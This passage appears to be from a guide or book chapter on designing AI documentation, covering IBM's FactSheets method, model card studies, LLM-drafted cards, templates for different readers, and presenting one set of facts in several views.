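In participatory design, affected people help design the document as well as answer questions about their needs. Richards and colleagues recommend inviting people such as applicants or patients. They argue that people who have experienced marginalisation are better at spotting potential harms, so their participation should produce a more complete template. In the earlier example of a city that sorts photographs of street damage, a resident of a crowded neighbourhood might ask about unequal repairs even if nobody on the FactSheet team had thought of it.

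Richards and colleagues do not report trying this, but Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Impact Assessment Card*. They held three focus groups with 12 people in total: five AI developers, three compliance experts and four members of the public. Participants listed what a short card about an AI system must, should, could and should not contain. They then read a report on an imaginary system that uses security cameras to find crime hotspots, and each sketched a card for it.

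The researchers drew eight requirements from these sessions, including plain language, possible risks and the steps taken to reduce them, and a way to report problems. One member of the public wanted the card to show straight away how safe the product was and who had certified it. The finished card includes information beyond the model itself, such as contact details for complaints and the responsible company's address.

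Bogucka and colleagues then tested the card on 235 other people. Each participant wrote two emails arguing for or against a system, one using a card and the other using a full report on a different system. Two of the researchers scored the emails out of 5 without knowing which document the writer had used. Members of the public averaged 2.92 with the card and 1.91 with the report, and took about a minute less with the card. Developers and compliance experts also wrote better emails in less time with the card.

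This is good evidence for a short, plain card, but not for participation itself, because the researchers did not test a similar card that designers had written on their own. The focus groups were also a convenience sample, recruited through a company mailing list and participants' own contacts, and everyone worked in industry or academia. The researchers did not seek out people who had been watched or stopped because of such a system, who might have asked for different facts.

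Some of the civil society interviewees had advised technology companies, but said that companies tended to consult them about models that were already well developed. By then it is difficult to question whether the model addresses the right problem. Smith and colleagues warn that participation can become a token exercise unless it gives people real influence over what gets built. For a template, such influence could mean giving job-seekers' question about appeals its own field, even if the agency would prefer not to answer it.

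## What producers know, forget and withhold

A template's field about appeals will stay empty unless somebody knows the answer and is willing to write it down. So in step 2 of IBM's method, the FactSheet team interviews the producers to find out which facts they and their tools can supply.

### Priya's interview

Richards and colleagues list eight questions for Priya, the fictional data scientist whose model Carmen has to validate. The first is which facts she wishes she could conveniently record. They suggest asking about one model, such as her latest or one that was especially important or hard to build.

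The next four questions cover things that perhaps only Priya knows. The team asks what she did while building the model that nobody else knows about. It asks which facts about the data, features (the inputs she derived from the data), algorithm, training and testing are important to note, and why. It also asks what she knows about this model, and about its domain, that may not be obvious to others. If she left out a year of loan applications because the bank had changed its form halfway through, her code would show that she deleted the rows but probably not why.

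The team then asks whether Priya knows who will read her facts and whether she and Carmen have discussed what Carmen needs. The last two questions, about risk, harm and compliance, are much the same as the last two for Carmen.

Tools can supply some facts without an interview. Many platforms calculate common accuracy measures automatically, and software can log a data transformation or a training run as it happens. In *Experiences with Improving the Transparency of AI Models and Services*, Hind and colleagues report that people liked the idea of FactSheets largely because they expected tools to capture much of what matters. But a log doesn't show what a model is intended for or which situations it is unsuitable for. A European checklist of the time included a question about whether developers had taken safeguards against people relying too much on a system, which only a knowledgeable person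 could answer.

Facts also come from many people and programs. A data steward may document the licence, and managers may settle other matters in meetings. Hind and colleagues found that most of these facts went unnoticed or were soon forgotten, and that the few on record were in unconnected systems. They proposed a shared interface through which any tool could post facts about a model to one repository. A single system containing every tool would be possible, but they thought it would place too many restrictions on how organisations work.

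### Nine developers and 39 questions

Hind and colleagues knew of no previously published work on the difficulties developers have in writing or reading AI documentation. They began by interviewing six data scientists, three of them from outside IBM's research and development organisation. One had to write long reports justifying the choice of one model over others. Another had to explain results to a manager with no background in statistics. All but the most senior thought FactSheets would be valuable.

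The researchers then asked nine developers at IBM to write a FactSheet for a model of their own. Each received a sample with 39 questions and answers, and could add or remove facts. The FactSheet was for a marketplace where users would search for and compare models. Later, six of the nine tried again with only ten questions, in one-hour sessions with a researcher. Afterwards, the researcher asked why they had included each fact. The developers appreciated the shorter form but still found the task difficult and time-consuming.

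Some developers had forgotten what they did. In one case, recovering how a data scientist had transformed the training data took several hours over two days, even though the dataset was small (1,000 rows, with 25 columns reduced to 12) and the data scientist was still available to help. The transformations were eventually found in a notebook, a file that mixes code, results and notes.

Most developers assumed that bias wasn't an issue for their model and marked the question "not applicable", even when further questions showed that it could be. Hind and colleagues warn that even developers who know how to measure bias may state only that the data contains no protected characteristics, such as race. That leaves out inputs correlated with race, such as a person's neighbourhood.

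Several participants worried about revealing proprietary details. A customer may need to know where the training data came from before adopting a model, but the same information could help a competitor. The developers often had no clear rule for deciding what to disclose.

The developers also knew their models so well that they left out information that seemed obvious to them but would have helped a less informed reader. The developer of a translation model considered it important to report a BLEU score, which measures how closely a machine's translation matches human ones. Specialists use the score to compare translation models, but a customer new to the field would need to know what it measures and what counts as a good result.

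The developers found it hard to know what readers would need. This is especially difficult in a marketplace, because a tester, a regulator and a software developer might all open the same page. Hind and colleagues found two exceptions, where the readers were known. In human resources, named groups reviewed pay and staff-retention models every year. In financial services, separate teams wrote documents of around 100 pages for regulators whose criteria they knew.

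Hind and colleagues suggest clearer wording, hints and sample answers for questions that people answer badly. If developers keep marking a question "not applicable", a series of smaller questions could help them think it through. Proprietary facts could stay on record but be hidden from readers without permission to see them. These measures wouldn't help developers recall a transformation they had forgotten, so the researchers also wanted developers to be able to post a short note while using a tool.

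All nine developers worked for one company, and the study doesn't count how many had each problem. It is good evidence that these problems occur but not of how common they are.

### What published model cards contain

Larger studies have found similar gaps in public documentation. Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023), in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, checked 132 model documents against 22 yes-or-no questions based on the model card proposal. The sample had 102 model cards from Hugging Face, GitHub and companies, and 30 ordinary GitHub documents for comparison. Eighteen of the 22 kinds of information appeared in fewer than half of the documents. Only 32% covered situations in which people should not use the model, and 35% included some discussion of bias or ethics. Fewer than 10% described how the developers had dealt with an ethical issue or gave any measurements. One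 company wrote that it had tried to avoid bias by leaving demographic data out of the model, the sort of answer Hind and colleagues had warned about.

In *Model Cards Revisited*, Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025) drew up a list of 43 requirements, mainly from 26 ethical guidelines, and looked for them in ten model cards from Hugging Face. Earlier researchers had recommended five of the cards, and the other five belonged to models that were trending in early 2025. The five recommended cards together covered 13 of the 43 requirements, and the five trending cards together covered 11.

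All ten cards had information about the quality of the data, training or results, and almost all stated intended uses. None explained how users could find out why the model gave a particular output. Some mentioned possible biases, but there was almost nothing on how the developers had looked for or reduced them. No card mentioned a trade-off, such as giving up some accuracy for fairness, although guidelines often discuss them.

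Producers are not responsible for all of these omissions. The original model card proposal covers only 20 of the 43 requirements and the FactSheet proposal covers 24, so a developer could complete either form and still leave out much of what the guidelines call for. Some requirements, such as a procedure for handling liability claims, may make little sense for a research group that gives its model away. Ten cards are too few to estimate how often developers omit each item.

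Readers also can't easily tell why a fact is missing. The developers may have forgotten it, decided not to publish it, or never looked into it. Puhlfürß and colleagues suspect that developers focus on capabilities to show their advantages over competitors, and that they lack either the guidance or the motivation to write about the rest.

It is unclear whether developers benefit from writing more about a model's limitations. *Learning From the Best* compared the most popular 10% of 66,909 Hugging Face models with the least popular 80%, using data from February 2026. When models were ranked by downloads, the median card length was 451 words for the popular group and 234 for the other group. When they were ranked by likes, the medians were 483 and 240. The popular models' cards also had more code examples and more links to code and papers. But the study didn't measure across the full set whether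 cards covered limitations or risks, so it doesn't show whether covering them attracts users or puts them off.

The study also does not establish that longer cards make models popular. A well-known company may have more users and more staff to write documentation. The study excluded models with fewer than two likes, which removed about 900,000 of the 967,000 models that had passed the earlier filters. Even its "unpopular" group had therefore attracted some attention, and the excluded models may well have even shorter cards.

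### Prompts and links in the developer's own tools

Bhat and colleagues concluded that encouragement alone was not enough. Hugging Face already called each model's main page a "model card" and offered training in how to write one, but only one of the 50 cards they sampled there discussed bias or ethics. They thought developers should get help with documentation while building a model, so that it doesn't become an afterthought.

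An earlier tool, the Model Card Toolkit, could fill in parts of a card from stored records of a model's development. Bhat and colleagues found only one public GitHub project that had used it to make a model card. They suggest that it was good at reporting statistics but did little to help with the sections that people have to write.

Their own tool, DocML, works inside JupyterLab, a program in which data scientists write notebooks. It shows the sections of a model card beside the code. Pointing at a heading shows what belongs there, and some headings link to good examples. When the user exports the card, DocML lists any sections that are still empty. It also provides traceability by linking sections of the card to the code they describe. After changing how the data is cleaned, a data scientist can follow the link to check whether the text still matches the code.

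Bhat and colleagues tested DocML with 16 people who had experience with notebooks and with sharing models. Eight used DocML and eight used an ordinary notebook, and all 16 had been told about model cards. Participants had about 20 minutes to choose between two models and improve an incomplete card, then another 20 to build a new model and update the documentation. The researchers had planted three errors in the incomplete card without telling the participants.

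Three of the eight people with DocML added something about ethics, such as the model's use of race as an input, while none of the other eight did. But a technical fault kept one of those three from using DocML until the end of the second task. Without that person, the comparison is two of seven against none of eight, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

DocML didn't help people find mistakes. Its users corrected nine of the 24 planted errors (three for each person), and the other group corrected ten. The links seemed to save effort, since most people with DocML used them to find the relevant code, while several people without it kept scrolling through the notebook. DocML users were also less likely to leave the notebook and the card inconsistent.

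Prompts seem most promising for questions that developers would otherwise dismiss. The people who wrote about race already had the data but needed a reason to mention it. A one-hour laboratory session cannot show whether they would still pay attention to the prompts after months of use.

### Drafting a card from existing files

Language models can now write much of a model card. Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026), in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, removed the existing cards of 48 models on Hugging Face and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write new ones. They gave it each model's remaining text files and the associated research paper, if there was one. They instructed it to use only these files, cite a source for every fact, and write "Insufficient information" where the files did not contain the answer.

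Of the 48 drafts, 26 had no factual errors. Each of the other 22 had one to three incorrect sections out of about 34, usually just one. About 60% of the errors were mismatches with the cited source, such as the wrong dataset size. Another 23% were guesses, such as a claim, based on a model's name, that it specialised in a language. The rest were mostly citations that the checkers could not confirm.

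The checkers were also language models. Two compared each section with the files it cited, and a third settled disagreements. Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of the main two, so it was checking its own work. The researchers did not verify the errors by hand.

Toma and colleagues also counted how many cards had no information under each heading. The table compares the drafts with the original cards, which the researchers had first sorted into the same template.

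| Information | Missing from original cards (of 48) | Missing from drafts (of 48) |
|---|---|---|
| How developers prepared the training data | 20 | 7 |
| How developers prepared the evaluation data | 36 | 20 |
| Which training datasets they used | 3 | 17 |
| Licence | 14 | 25 |
| Caveats | 3 | 12 |
| Ethical considerations | 13 | 15 |
| Results for combinations of groups | 44 | 41 |

The drafts often recovered technical steps that developers had left out of their cards. They also omitted facts that were in the original cards, probably because many developers had recorded their training datasets or licence nowhere else in the files.

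Research papers were by far the most useful source. Twenty-six of the models had one, and the researchers wrote new drafts for those models without using the paper. None of the new drafts gave a reason for the choice of training data, and 23 did not identify the evaluation datasets. Removing the configuration files made much less difference. Those files list a model's technical settings but rarely include the reasons for them.

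Most models would be harder to document this way than these 48, which were all popular and had cards of at least 1,000 words, more than twice the median for popular models in *Learning From the Best*. Developers who write cards that long probably leave more information in their other files too.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MetaGAI*, tested drafting on a larger scale, with 2,541 entries for models and datasets. They first had several language models build a reference card for each entry from facts in its paper, code repository and Hugging Face page. They then gave ten other language model set-ups only the paper and measured what share of the reference card's completed fields each one filled. The best, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3, filled 79% of the fields for models and 70% for datasets. On average, the systems filled more than 70% of fields for explicit information such as a model's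 basic details, but fewer than half for ethical considerations.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the remaining gap mainly to the limits of language models, which can miss facts scattered through long documents. When they gave the best system all three sources for 100 entries, two human raters' scores hardly changed. But those scores measured card quality, and the researchers did not report whether the system filled more fields. The same Qwen model had helped build the reference cards, which may have given it an advantage. The tested systems date from 2025, and current ones would probably find more such facts.

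### Facts that nobody recorded

Reading existing documents more carefully won't fill every gap. Zhang and colleagues counted only the fields that their reference cards had filled from such documents. If nobody had written down why a team rejected a dataset, the reference card lacked the reason too, and a draft could score 100% without it.

The lost data transformation at IBM shows what automatic drafting can and cannot recover. The notebook still existed, so a language model with access to the developer's files could probably have found it in minutes and seen how 25 columns became 12. If the data scientist never noted why, the only way to find out is to ask, and the data scientist may already have forgotten.

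Other facts don't exist until someone does more work. If nobody tested a model on older women, no document contains the result. An AI agent with the model and suitable data might be able to run that evaluation now, but the business owner would still have to decide the intended use, and somebody would have to decide which groups matter for it. A drafting tool inside the company might easily find proprietary facts, but the company would still have to decide whether to publish them.

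A language model may also fill a gap with something plausible. When Toma and colleagues used an older Gemini model to sort the original cards into the template, it added unsupported material about intended users to 15 of the 48 cards, often a stock list such as researchers, developers, businesses and educators. Such a list is especially unhelpful in consumer-first documentation because it looks like the result of step 1 even though nobody has spoken to any readers. Agreement between several models writing the same section is not a reliable check either. Zhang and colleagues found that their three models' drafts agreed closely about ethical considerations, mostly because the models had little evidence and produced similar placeholder text.

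A FactSheet team could still save time by having a language model write a draft before the team interviews Priya. She could check the technical facts against their sources, and the team could spend the interview on the fields marked "Insufficient information". The team should interview her soon after she finishes the model, while she still remembers why she left out that year of loan applications.

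## Turning readers' needs into a template

After interviewing Carmen and Priya, the FactSheet team knows roughly what the validator needs and what the data scientist can supply. In step 3, the team uses this information to create a template that producers can fill in for each model.

### Categories and wording

The team first groups the questions into categories. Richards and colleagues suggest that Carmen might want all the scores under "Model Performance". A category called "Potential Sources of Error" could cover how representative the training data is and how sensitive the model is to drift in incoming data. Priya would learn these facts at different stages of her work, so a template that followed the order of development would probably separate them. Carmen needs them together because both help her judge whether the model will fail on next year's loan applications.

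Organisations also differ in which categories need the most detail. One may care much more about risk assessments and compliance than about how a data scientist built the model. Another may need detailed questions about deliberate attacks because of the kind of models it makes.

The questions should be "both understandable and evocative" for Priya, so that her answers are short and relevant. A good example from IBM's template for its public model catalogue is "Based on your experience, in what circumstances does the model perform poorly?" This prompts data scientists to mention problems they noticed while working as well as formal test results. The same template gives much less guidance on bias, which appears only as a single word in a list of performance measures.

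IBM's template for an ethics board has a better question about bias. Producers must describe every possible issue "even if there are no protected attributes in the training data". Hind and colleagues had feared that developers might dismiss the subject by writing that the data leaves out race, and this wording rules out that answer.

The catalogue template marks its questions on training data and on the model itself "if appropriate". Some flexibility makes sense in a catalogue with many kinds of model, but the wording also lets developers skip these questions. A short note on when they don't apply would be safer.

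IBM's researchers had little earlier work to guide such choices. Piorkowski, González and colleagues (2020) noted in *Towards evaluating and eliciting high-quality documentation for intelligent systems* that little was known about what makes this kind of documentation good. They proposed a set of quality measures and used them to compare three ways of getting the information from people.

### Where each answer comes from

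The team decides for each question whether a tool or a person will supply the answer. If a tool records the answer, Priya may need some control over how often and in how much detail, since a log of every experiment could make the few that mattered hard to find. If a person writes the answer, the template can include a hint or an example. The team also considers any legal or business limits on what producers may write, and whether other software will need to read the answers.

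IBM used both interviews and software to document a model that predicts mortgage approvals. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, describes the example in *Use cases using the IBM Factsheets* (2023). Interviews supplied the free-form answers, such as the model's purpose and required tests. Software recorded how the data scientist changed the data, which new inputs they defined and which tests were run.

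### The trial copy and the real producers

In step 4, the team itself fills in the template. It considers whether Carmen would understand the answers and have enough detail to make her decisions, and what might encourage Priya to give more useful answers.

Filling in a trial copy can help the team as well as the reader. A machine learning researcher at the healthcare organisation told Piorkowski and colleagues that the template forced her team to answer questions it may have thought about but had never documented. But three team members mentioned the extra effort, because whoever fills in the trial copy may have to complete fields on unfamiliar subjects. They could reasonably leave those fields blank, since the trial mainly tests the questions.

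In step 5, the real producers take over filling in the FactSheet. Whoever would normally state the model's purpose does so, the data scientist describes development and testing, the validator describes validation, and the operations engineer describes deployment. If one person does most of this work, that person can complete the whole FactSheet. The team rewrites questions as problems appear and notes anyone else who might have facts to contribute.

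The healthcare teams ran steps 5 and 6 together, asking each kind of reader for comments as soon as they had enough content for that reader. One team's lead software architect turned the method into a six-week schedule because he wanted firmer guidance on how long it should take.

Their experience is a weak test of step 5, though. The people who designed the template were mostly the same people who supplied the facts, so they already knew what each question meant. The IBM developers who had to complete a form written by others found it difficult.

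### An object detector in a catalogue

Richards and colleagues use Object Detector, a model in IBM's public catalogue, as an example to show the results of their method. The model finds and labels 80 kinds of object, including people, bicycles and cars.

The FactSheet gives a developer browsing the catalogue several reasons for caution. The model does best on images that resemble its training data and have good resolution and lighting, and does badly on dim or low-resolution images and on objects that are partly cut off. The entry for domain shift, which covers how well the model handles data unlike its training data, contains only a note that no evaluation was done.

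The FactSheet also covers robustness, meaning how stable the model's results are when an image is altered. IBM's researchers took 100 test images and added noise, blur and other distortions at five levels of severity. They checked whether the model still found the same number of objects, gave them the same labels and put them in the same places. Suppose the model finds a person and a teddy bear in the original photograph, but a person and a dog in the noisy one. The two results contain three different labels and share one, so the score for labels is 1/3. Even at the mildest level, random noise or blur reduced the stability of the results to about 50%.

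The model also performed poorly against deliberate attacks, where slight noise is added to an image to make the model miss or mislabel an object. Robustness takes up more than half of the FactSheet's ten pages. That may suit a developer who expects such attacks, but other readers have to get through several pages of test settings before reaching the short but important list of conditions in which the model performs poorly.

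### The same detector before an ethics board

In the city that sorts residents' photographs of street damage, Object Detector performs only the first step. The service then categorises the damage and uses the phone's location to send the right repair crew.

Richards and colleagues published eight questions from a possible template for the city's ethics board and left the list open-ended. The table compares these eight with all ten catalogue questions. "Distributions" refers to how the data divides among categories, and the GDPR is the European Union's data protection law.

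| Catalogue template | Board's template (published part) | Decision behind the difference |
|---|---|---|
| What the model is for | What the service does | Board: whether the city should use the whole service |
| The domain it was designed for | – | Developer: whether the model suits the planned product |
| Training data, if appropriate | Training data in detail, including distributions | Board: whether the training images are enough like residents' photographs |
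| Information about the model, if appropriate | Classes of model in the service | Board: where the service belongs on a general scale of risk |
| Inputs and outputs | – | Developer: how much work it would take to connect the model |
| Performance: accuracy, bias, robustness and domain shift | All possible issues of bias and fairness | Board: whether some neighbourhoods would unfairly get more repairs |
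| Test set | Test data in detail, including distributions | Board: whether the tests covered poor lighting, busy scenes and odd angles |
| When the model does particularly well | – | Developer: whether to choose this model or keep looking |
| When it performs poorly | Which inputs the service handles poorly | Board: whether untrained users will often send such photographs |
| Whether users can get an explanation | – | Developer: whether the product can give reasons for its results |
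| – | Data handling in detail | Board: whether the service protects residents' privacy |
| – | GDPR compliance in detail | Board: whether the service would be lawful in the EU |

The board needs less detail about the model's architecture because it won't retrain or repair the model. It needs more detail about data handling because of the risk to residents' privacy. Richards and colleagues note that some of these answers may be optional inside a company with well-established controls. An outside board would need evidence that the controls exist.

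Four catalogue questions have no match in the published part of the template. The board has little use for a description of inputs and outputs, but it might well want to know whether the service can explain its results. That question may be in the unpublished part.

The city could answer some of the board's questions by copying from the catalogue FactSheet, such as its warning about poor lighting. The noise test is also relevant, because residents will send blurred photographs. But the entry on bias relies on a study of gender errors in image captions, states that nobody had fully evaluated other kinds of bias, and contains nothing about neighbourhoods. The FactSheet also covers only the detector, so it gives no results for the step that categorises the damage. Somebody would have to test the whole service on photographs from different parts of the city before the board could get proper answers.

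Documentation written for people who build with models often leaves this kind of gap. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) reviews earlier studies and concludes that current documentation favours facts about how a model was developed over facts needed to reuse and oversee it later. One of those studies found that models performed significantly differently in independent use from what their providers had claimed.

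IBM's example explains why two templates for the same model should differ. It can't show that these eight questions would satisfy a real board, because the city and its board are invented and nobody interviewed a board member.

### An audio classifier and its new readers

IBM developed another catalogue FactSheet for a model that takes a ten-second sound clip and returns the five most likely kinds of sound in it. According to the OECD, the first version came from interviews with the data scientists who built the model. Those interviews helped identify what a developer or customer might need to know. Experts in the field and possible users then helped refine the FactSheet over several rounds. The whole process took about a week of effort.

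IBM's published method starts with consumers, but here the process started with producers. This seems acceptable for a first draft, as long as later readers can change the questions as well as the answers. Otherwise the template will mostly contain what the data scientists already thought was important.

The template changed again for readers who were buying AI products. The GovAI Coalition's *AI FactSheet for Third Party Systems*, a form for companies that sell to public agencies, includes IBM's audio classifier as its example. The form keeps most of IBM's headings and adds a questionnaire about the system's impact and fields for the vendor's name, the update procedure and any local regulations. The update field is useful because an agency may depend on a system for years and needs to know whether it can refuse a new version. The form has no field for domain shift, although an agency whose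 data differs from the vendor's would have good reason to want one.

### Base plus extensions

Step 7 is to make further templates for other readers, such as review boards, regulators, sales staff and members of the public. A new reader may need only a different layout of the same facts. Richards and colleagues expect the work to go faster the second time. They advise teams to revise old templates when the organisation moves into a new field or starts using new kinds of model.

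Piorkowski and colleagues found that some facts from IBM's earlier templates were still useful to the healthcare teams, including the model's purpose, training data, inputs, and outputs. The teams then added fields for their own domain, such as the patient group a model concerns. Piorkowski and colleagues call this "base plus extensions" and expect it to become the main way of reusing templates.

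Model cards have developed similarly. *PASTA* (2026), which presents a tool for checking AI systems against several policies at once, describes model cards adapted for particular domains and others that add what the EU's AI Act requires.

The base template also needs revision. *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation* (2026) presents software that regularly compares the model cards in a public repository with a reference template, so that the template can keep up with good practice. The comparison could reveal useful new fields, but a team should be careful about removing fields that developers rarely complete, such as unsuitable uses, because readers may still need them.

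Reusing templates also partly addresses the complaint that tailoring them multiplies work. The healthcare organisation's first template needed little change for its later models, even though they differed greatly in type and use. The reported times are less encouraging. Two people spent 15 and 24 hours on the first model, and three spent 8, 10 and 15 hours on the second. One data scientist who spent 8 hours on the second model then spent 24 on the third, whose FactSheet was still unfinished. Reusing a template saves the work of choosing questions, but people still have to find the facts, discuss them with readers and write them down.

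Links between documents can prevent some repetition. *TechOps* (2025) proposes separate templates for datasets, models and applications, designed to meet the AI Act's requirements. The document for an application refers to the documents for its models and datasets. The city's FactSheet could therefore link to Object Detector's FactSheet instead of repeating its test results, and use its own pages for privacy and neighbourhoods. The link would have to point to the exact version of the model that the city uses.

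### Keeping models comparable

The more serious objection is that readers can't easily compare models if every supplier tailors its own template. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) describes comparability as essential to decisions about a model before and after it goes into use. A city choosing between two detectors may find that one supplier reports results in poor lighting while the other reports only overall accuracy.

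Public documentation is already inconsistent. *AI Transparency Atlas* examined documentation for five leading models and 100 model cards from Hugging Face, and found 947 different section names. Information about usage appeared under 97 names, evaluation under 52, training under 38 and the licence under eight. Tailoring probably caused little of this, since few of the developers are likely to have interviewed their readers first. But the inconsistency shows how hard comparison becomes when developers don't use the same basic headings.

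Piorkowski and colleagues suggest a nearly universal top level, with specialised details in levels below it. They compare this to shopping for household products, where a buyer first sees the capacity and energy rating and can then look up how the product works. Their 2024 revision of the paper, *A Field Study of a Human-Centered Process for Increasing AI Transparency*, leaves out the levels but keeps "base plus extensions". *AI Transparency Atlas* similarly proposes 20 to 30 essential fields that developers would add to whatever format they already use.

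A core set of facts shared across fact sheets lets readers compare models, but only on those facts. Purpose, training data, and inputs and outputs are enough to rule out unsuitable models, but not to show which of the remaining models performs best.

Sharing a heading for performance isn't enough either. Object Detector has a "mean average precision" of 21 out of 100, while the audio classifier has one of 0.357 out of 1. It would be meaningless to conclude that the audio classifier is better, even though both figures come under the same catalogue question and have the same name, because one model finds objects and the other identifies sounds. Even two object detectors are comparable only if their developers tested them on the same images in the same way. *AI Transparency Atlas* sensibly includes the exact names of the main tests among its essential fields.

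Software can now resolve much of the inconsistency in headings. *AI Transparency Atlas* used language models to find public information about 50 models and sort it into a single framework, for less than $3 in total. This method measured how complete the documentation was, but it couldn't make results from different tests comparable or supply results for tests that nobody had run.

The best template probably has a short core with strict definitions, including which tests developers must run for each type of model, and extensions that organisations can design freely. A city could use the core to narrow twenty detectors to three, then ask the suppliers of those three how their models perform on crowded streets.

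## Presenting one set of facts in several views

A template determines which facts producers record, but not how each reader sees them. The FactSheet team could store each fact once and present it in several views, such as one for Carmen, the validator, and another for the business owner. If the team wrote a separate document for each of them, it would have to keep both up to date.

### How one record becomes several views

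Producers enter their facts in a shared record. For each view, the team decides which facts to include, how much to shorten them, how to word them and how to lay them out. If a fact changes, the producer corrects the record, and software can update every view that uses it.

In an invented example, a hospital has a model that searches patients' records for undiagnosed kidney disease. The developers tested it on the records of 1,000 patients, 50 of whom had the disease. The model found 41 of the 50 and missed nine, so its sensitivity, the share of true cases it finds, was 82%. It also flagged 59 patients without the disease. The business owner had asked for a sensitivity of at least 75%.

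| Reader | View |
|---|---|
| Model validator | Sensitivity 82% (41 of 50 true cases; 95% confidence interval 69% to 90%). False alarms: 59 of 950. |
| AI operations engineer | Expected sensitivity 82%. Recalculate after every 50 confirmed cases. Investigate if below 75%. |
| Business owner | Met the 75% minimum, but in a test too small to be sure. Missed 9 of 50 patients with the disease. |
| Patient whom the model did not flag | The program found no signs of kidney disease in your records, but it can miss people. In a test, 9 of the 900 people it did not flag had the disease. Tell your doctor about any symptoms. |

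Carmen needs the number of true cases as well as the percentage. Fifty is a small sample, so the model's real sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 69% to 90%. If the model had found 410 of 500 true cases, the percentage would be the same but the range would be 78% to 85%. Since 69% is below the owner's minimum, Carmen might ask for a larger test before she approves the model.

The operations engineer needs a figure to compare with current results, and sample size also matters for this comparison. The engineer investigates if the model finds 37 or fewer of 50 confirmed cases. A result that low would occur about one time in ten even if the model's sensitivity were still 82%.

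Patients need different figures, which show how likely they are to be ill given the model's result. In the test, 41 of the 100 people whom the model flagged had the disease, as did nine of the 900 it did not flag, or 1%. Someone who learned only that the model finds 82% of cases might think that an unflagged patient has an 18% chance of being ill.

If the developers had stored only "82%", nobody could work out Carmen's range or the patient's 1%. It is therefore better to store the original counts and let software calculate the rest. The advice about symptoms still has to come from the hospital, because it isn't in the test record.

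### Full documents, tables and slides

Richards and colleagues point FactSheet teams to the samples on IBM's public website, AI FactSheets 360, which shows FactSheets as a full document, a table and a set of slides.

A data science manager at the healthcare organisation that tried the method told Piorkowski and colleagues that one of the samples made him realise that "the same facts can be represented in different ways".

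Putting facts in a condensed table makes them easier to find, but somebody still has to reword them for readers who don't know the terms. Sacramento County's *AI FactSheet* describes IBM's audio classifier in a table with one row for each topic. The row on updates is short and useful to a buyer: the model usually changes once a year, and customers who don't want the new version cannot keep using the system. The row on inputs specifies a ten-second clip in "signed 16-bit PCM" format, which is exact enough for a programmer but means little to most buyers. The row on performance has a technical score that a buyer may not know how to judge.

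### Basic and full reports in IBM's software

IBM also built FactSheets into its commercial governance software. IBM's *Viewing model and deployment details with AI Factsheets* describes information "presented in layers", where users start with an overview and click through to a model's details. A later version arranges a factsheet by stage (develop, validate and operate), and users click a category such as "Parameters" to see the settings.

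People who don't use the software can receive a report. According to IBM's *Generating reports for factsheets and model use cases (AI Factsheets)*, users can export one as a PDF, a web page or a Word document, and for a model use case they can choose a basic or full report. The basic report contains the facts from the overview and assets tabs, and the full report adds details about the models and where the organisation has deployed them.

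These versions differ in how much they contain but have the same intended readers. Carmen would probably want the full report, but the basic one would not help an affected person much more, since it is a selection of the same entries. Organisations can make their own report templates, so a FactSheet team could design one for each kind of reader. The team would need a programmer's help to download the existing template through a programming interface and edit its code. IBM's own examples of customisation cover adding a company's branding and replacing the IBM logo.

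Exported reports also link to attached files instead of including them, so the reader has to download the files from the software. If a data scientist attached the bias analysis as a separate file, an outside reviewer without an account might never see it.

By 2026, IBM no longer supported AI Factsheets as a separate product. Customers must use version 5.4 within watsonx.governance, a larger product that also covers generative AI (IBM, *AI Factsheets*). The service still records a model's purpose, measured characteristics and history, and IBM names validators and approvers as the people who use these facts. The commercial product has kept the shared record, but its standard reports adapt the facts to different readers less than the research proposed.

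### Interactive model cards

On a screen, readers can choose how much detail to see and even try the model. *Interactive Model Cards* (Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues, 2022) describes a card of this kind, designed for analysts who use machine learning at work but have no formal training in it. Its example is a model that labels sentences as positive or negative.

They first showed a mock-up and a standard model card to ten experts in machine learning, language technology and AI ethics. All ten doubted that such analysts would understand the standard card or know what to do with the information, and all said it had too much text to skim.

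The researchers then built a working version. One part summarised the model in bullet points and showed technical details only when the reader expanded an entry. The other part showed the model's performance, including results for sentences that mentioned characteristics such as race or gender. Readers could add their own sentence, see how the model labelled it, and disagree with the label. They could also upload a dataset. A warning appeared if a group contained too few sentences for a reliable result. One expert had shown why the warning was necessary by concluding that the model did well for a group before noticing how small the group was.

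Twenty analysts tried the interactive card in one-hour sessions. Half rarely or never used programming tools, and half used them at least weekly. Each analyst first explored the model's existing card on Hugging Face, then watched a demonstration of the interactive card and explored it.

Almost half of the 20 readers could not correctly explain what the model did from the existing card. Some knew that it classified text but not that it judged sentiment, and one mistook the training dataset for the model. Three of those who answered correctly were not confident. Yet Crisan and colleagues list 11 of the 20 as having advanced or expert skills in machine learning or data science. The confusion arose partly because readers had to combine two cards, one for the model and one for the more general model it was based on.

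Eighteen analysts found the interactive card easier to read and understand, and 15 said they would use it in their daily work. Four felt that the text, charts and options were too much. Many of the features that helped, such as plainer wording, highlighting and warnings, would work just as well on an ordinary page.

This is strong evidence that the existing card failed its readers, but weaker evidence that interactivity was the solution. Everyone saw the existing card first, so they already knew something about the model when the demonstration began. The study also relied on what people said about the interactive card and didn't measure how many could explain the model from that card alone.

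The new card did little to help readers think about ethics. Only four analysts thought its ethically challenging examples could start a discussion. Another pointed out that "bias" is also a technical term in machine learning and said he had not connected it with discrimination. For a reader like him, a heading such as "Groups for whom the model works badly" would be clearer.

One expert objected that interactive features make a card more subjective, and wanted them to look clearly different from the standard information. This seems right, because two colleagues who each test a model on their own sentences may form opposite opinions of it, so they need a fixed set of results that both can see.

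### Two ways to read the same test result

*Evaluation Cards*, the tool with a plain-language mode and a research mode, comes closest to storing facts once. Its software splits each incoming report into single results, one for each combination of model, benchmark (a standard test) and measure. It maps names such as "gpt-4" and "OpenAI GPT-4" to the same model and keeps the original name in case someone needs to check it. A daily process rebuilds the pages from these records.

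The summary mode, written in plain language, is the default. The developers based the two modes partly on interviews with 12 people between February and April 2026. Seven did technical work and five worked in policy, though three of those five also had technical roles. Nearly all the technical interviewees wanted to know whether they could repeat a test. The policy interviewees wanted clear conclusions because they had little time to piece together technical details.

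The two modes present the same information in different words and amounts.

| Information in the record | Research mode | Summary mode |
|---|---|---|
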